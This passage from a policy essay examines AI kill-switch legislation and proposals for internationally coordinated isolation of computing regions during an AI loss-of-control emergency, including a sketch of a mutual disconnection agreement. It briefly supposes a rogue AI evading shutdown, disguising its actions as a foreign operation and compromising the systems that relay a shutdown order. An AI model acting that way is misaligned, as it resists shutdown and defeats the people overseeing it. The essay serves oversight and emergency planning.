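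None of these bills seems close to becoming law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in mid-September that there was no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Sanders's or a separate safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that there was almost no chance left of Congress acting before the November elections. In mid-November Feldgoise and colleagues still described the kill-switch bills as proposals. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

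California's governor, Gavin Newsom, instead issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch, with a role for an expert panel. The panel could do useful preparatory work, especially if it included carriers and utilities as well as AI companies. But an executive order mainly directs state agencies. California would probably need a new law to impose lasting duties and penalties on private companies, and it couldn't give orders to data centres in Virginia or Ohio.

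The British government rejected a parliamentary amendment on shutting down data centres in an AI emergency, which would have covered facilities directly, unlike the American bills. Britain already has a broader power over networks than the United States. Under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, a minister can have the regulator Ofcom suspend or restrict a network or service to protect public safety or national security, even without a threat of war. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Like the American bills, that power applies to the developer, so it wouldn't reach copies the developer doesn't control.

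The variety of these proposals supports the argument in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. A power to isolate regions would need especially clear answers, because most of the people it affected would have nothing to do with the AI system.

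### Why one country may not be enough

A government usually needs no permission from abroad to cut its own country's links. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, lets each member suspend international services as long as it immediately notifies the others. Isolating another country is much harder, because every country with a link to it has to cooperate. Suppose an AI system is running in country A, which has cables to B, C and D. A's government can order its own carriers to close all three. If it refuses, the governments of B, C and D each have to close their own ends. If D leaves its cable open, traffic between A and the other two can go through D.

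Cooperation would also make the cut more reliable, because either end can shut down a link. If each end has an independent 90% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. Cutting off A's power depends even more on its consent. Neighbours might be able to stop exporting electricity to A, but they have no lawful way to switch off power stations and generators inside A.

For the largest AI systems, A would often be the United States, which has most of the world's advanced AI clusters. Other governments would then depend on a country that has no clear domestic power to isolate its own regions. The United States would depend on other governments to act against copies abroad.

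Governments may also disagree about who is responsible. Attribution was a central problem in a crisis simulation RAND ran, because participants had to plan a response to an attack without knowing whether a rogue AI system or a human adversary was behind it. If an AI system is acting on its own, the country that hosts it is a potential partner and should get the evidence immediately, but if that country's government launched the attack, the evidence could help it avoid detection. An AI system might disguise its actions as a foreign operation to delay a joint response.

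Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on some measures that don't depend on attribution. Suspending a suspect server or blocking a large outgoing transfer makes sense whether an AI system or a foreign spy is responsible. Isolating a whole region could wait for better evidence. The RAND study by Somani and colleagues describes such preparation as necessary because responders may have little time once they discover a loss of control.

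### Chip registries and a wider halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed much broader controls. Two of its researchers, Barnett and Scher, call for an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development and use around the world. Disconnecting a region in an emergency would require only some of these means, but it too would depend on knowing where the chips are.

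MIRI's 2025 draft of an international agreement would require countries to put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. Even one of the eight-chip B200 servers described earlier would exceed that limit. If countries complied, officials would know where many of the unlisted machines in case 3 were and could contact their owners directly.

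The draft wouldn't cover small models, which run on desktop computers below the threshold, or stored copies, which need no AI chips. Governments would also have to find chips that people had already smuggled or hidden. The agreement depends on the United States and China leading it together, and the MIRI researchers acknowledged that the political will for this didn't exist. A registry of large sites would be much more modest but still useful in an emergency, so it may be a better place to start.

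### What a mutual disconnection agreement might contain

No government seems to have published an agreement for isolating computing regions in an AI emergency. The table outlines what one might contain.

| Subject | Possible commitment |
|---|---|
| Contacts | Each country keeps a duty officer and a deputy available at all hours, with a communication channel that doesn't use the public internet |
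| Warning | A country notifies the others within an hour of a suspected loss of control that could affect them |
| Requests | The requesting country shares its evidence; the host takes small, reversible measures at once and decides on isolation within a few hours |
| Links | Each country keeps an up-to-date map of the cables, exchanges and private backbones that cross its borders |
| Essential services | Countries agree which emergency connections stay open and restrict what they can carry |
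| Verification | Operators test each link from both ends, and foreign inspectors can visit suspect sites |
| Return | The isolation expires unless both sides renew it, and they reconnect in stages |
| Costs | Countries that benefit help to compensate the country that disconnects |

Some of the necessary agreements have precedents. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires each member to keep a contact point available around the clock. These agreements mainly deal with information and legal assistance, which governments can promise much more easily than cutting off part of their own economies.

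The map of links would be a particularly sensitive part of the agreement, because an enemy could use it to choose which cables to sabotage. Countries might keep their maps secret and promise only that they can, for example, close all foreign links to a named region within two hours. They could demonstrate this in a drill that briefly disconnects a small test network.

A government that would otherwise refuse to isolate a region might agree if other countries compensated it. Suppose isolating the region costs its own country $20 billion and prevents an expected $30 billion of harm, of which only $6 billion would fall on that country. The country would lose $14 billion by acting, although the world as a whole would gain $10 billion. Other countries would gain $24 billion, so any payment between $14 billion and $24 billion would leave both sides better off. The countries would have to agree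 on a formula beforehand, because nobody could negotiate the payment during an emergency developing by the hour.

### Abuse, attack and competition

Governments could use any power to isolate regions for censorship, and legal limits would only partly prevent this. A law could restrict the power to sites with AI servers, require a judge to review each order within a day, and require the government to publish its reasons soon afterwards. The AI Kill Switch Act is relatively weak on openness. It would exempt the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, and it sets no deadline for the department's mandatory reports to Congress on every emergency order. Some secrecy is reasonable while an AI system might learn from what officials publish, but it is much harder to justify once the emergency is over.

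A government that ignores its own courts could ignore these limits too. This is a strong reason not to build equipment that lets one official at a console disconnect a region. If many companies have to carry out an order separately, each can check whether it is lawful, and a mistaken or corrupt order is harder to complete. Justified orders would also take longer.

Centralised controls would also attract attackers. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, opposes Lieu and Moran's bill. A hostile government or criminal group that gained control of a regional switch could cause an enormous outage. An AI system could attack the switch too, and Colgan and colleagues warn that an agent might compromise the computers that would relay a shutdown order.

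Whether a switch is worth having depends on how likely a real emergency is and how likely a wrongful disconnection is. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an emergency in which isolation would prevent $500 billion of harm at a cost of $50 billion. The switch then has an expected benefit of $4.5 billion a year. If a wrongful disconnection also costs $50 billion, that benefit disappears once the chance of one exceeds 9% a year. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why protecting the switch from misuse can matter as much as making it fast. Operators could require two people to approve each order, confirm it through a second channel and keep the most powerful controls offline. They would have to test these precautions in drills to make sure they could still reach the controls in an emergency.

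Some governments may refuse to take part because they don't want foreigners to have any control over their infrastructure. The agreement outlined above would leave each government in charge of its own territory, which makes it easier to accept but also lets a government refuse a request when it matters most. Other countries could prepare for a refusal by planning how to close their own ends of the links to that country and agreeing not to relay its traffic.

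Competition creates a similar difficulty. A company that maintains shutdown tools and runs drills spends money that its rivals may save, and a country that isolates a region loses business to countries that stay connected. Requiring the same preparations of every company that sells in a large market would reduce the disadvantage to any one of them. Countries could agree not to exploit a disconnection, for example by poaching the region's cloud customers while it is offline. That promise would be hard to enforce, so compensation would probably do more to persuade a reluctant government.
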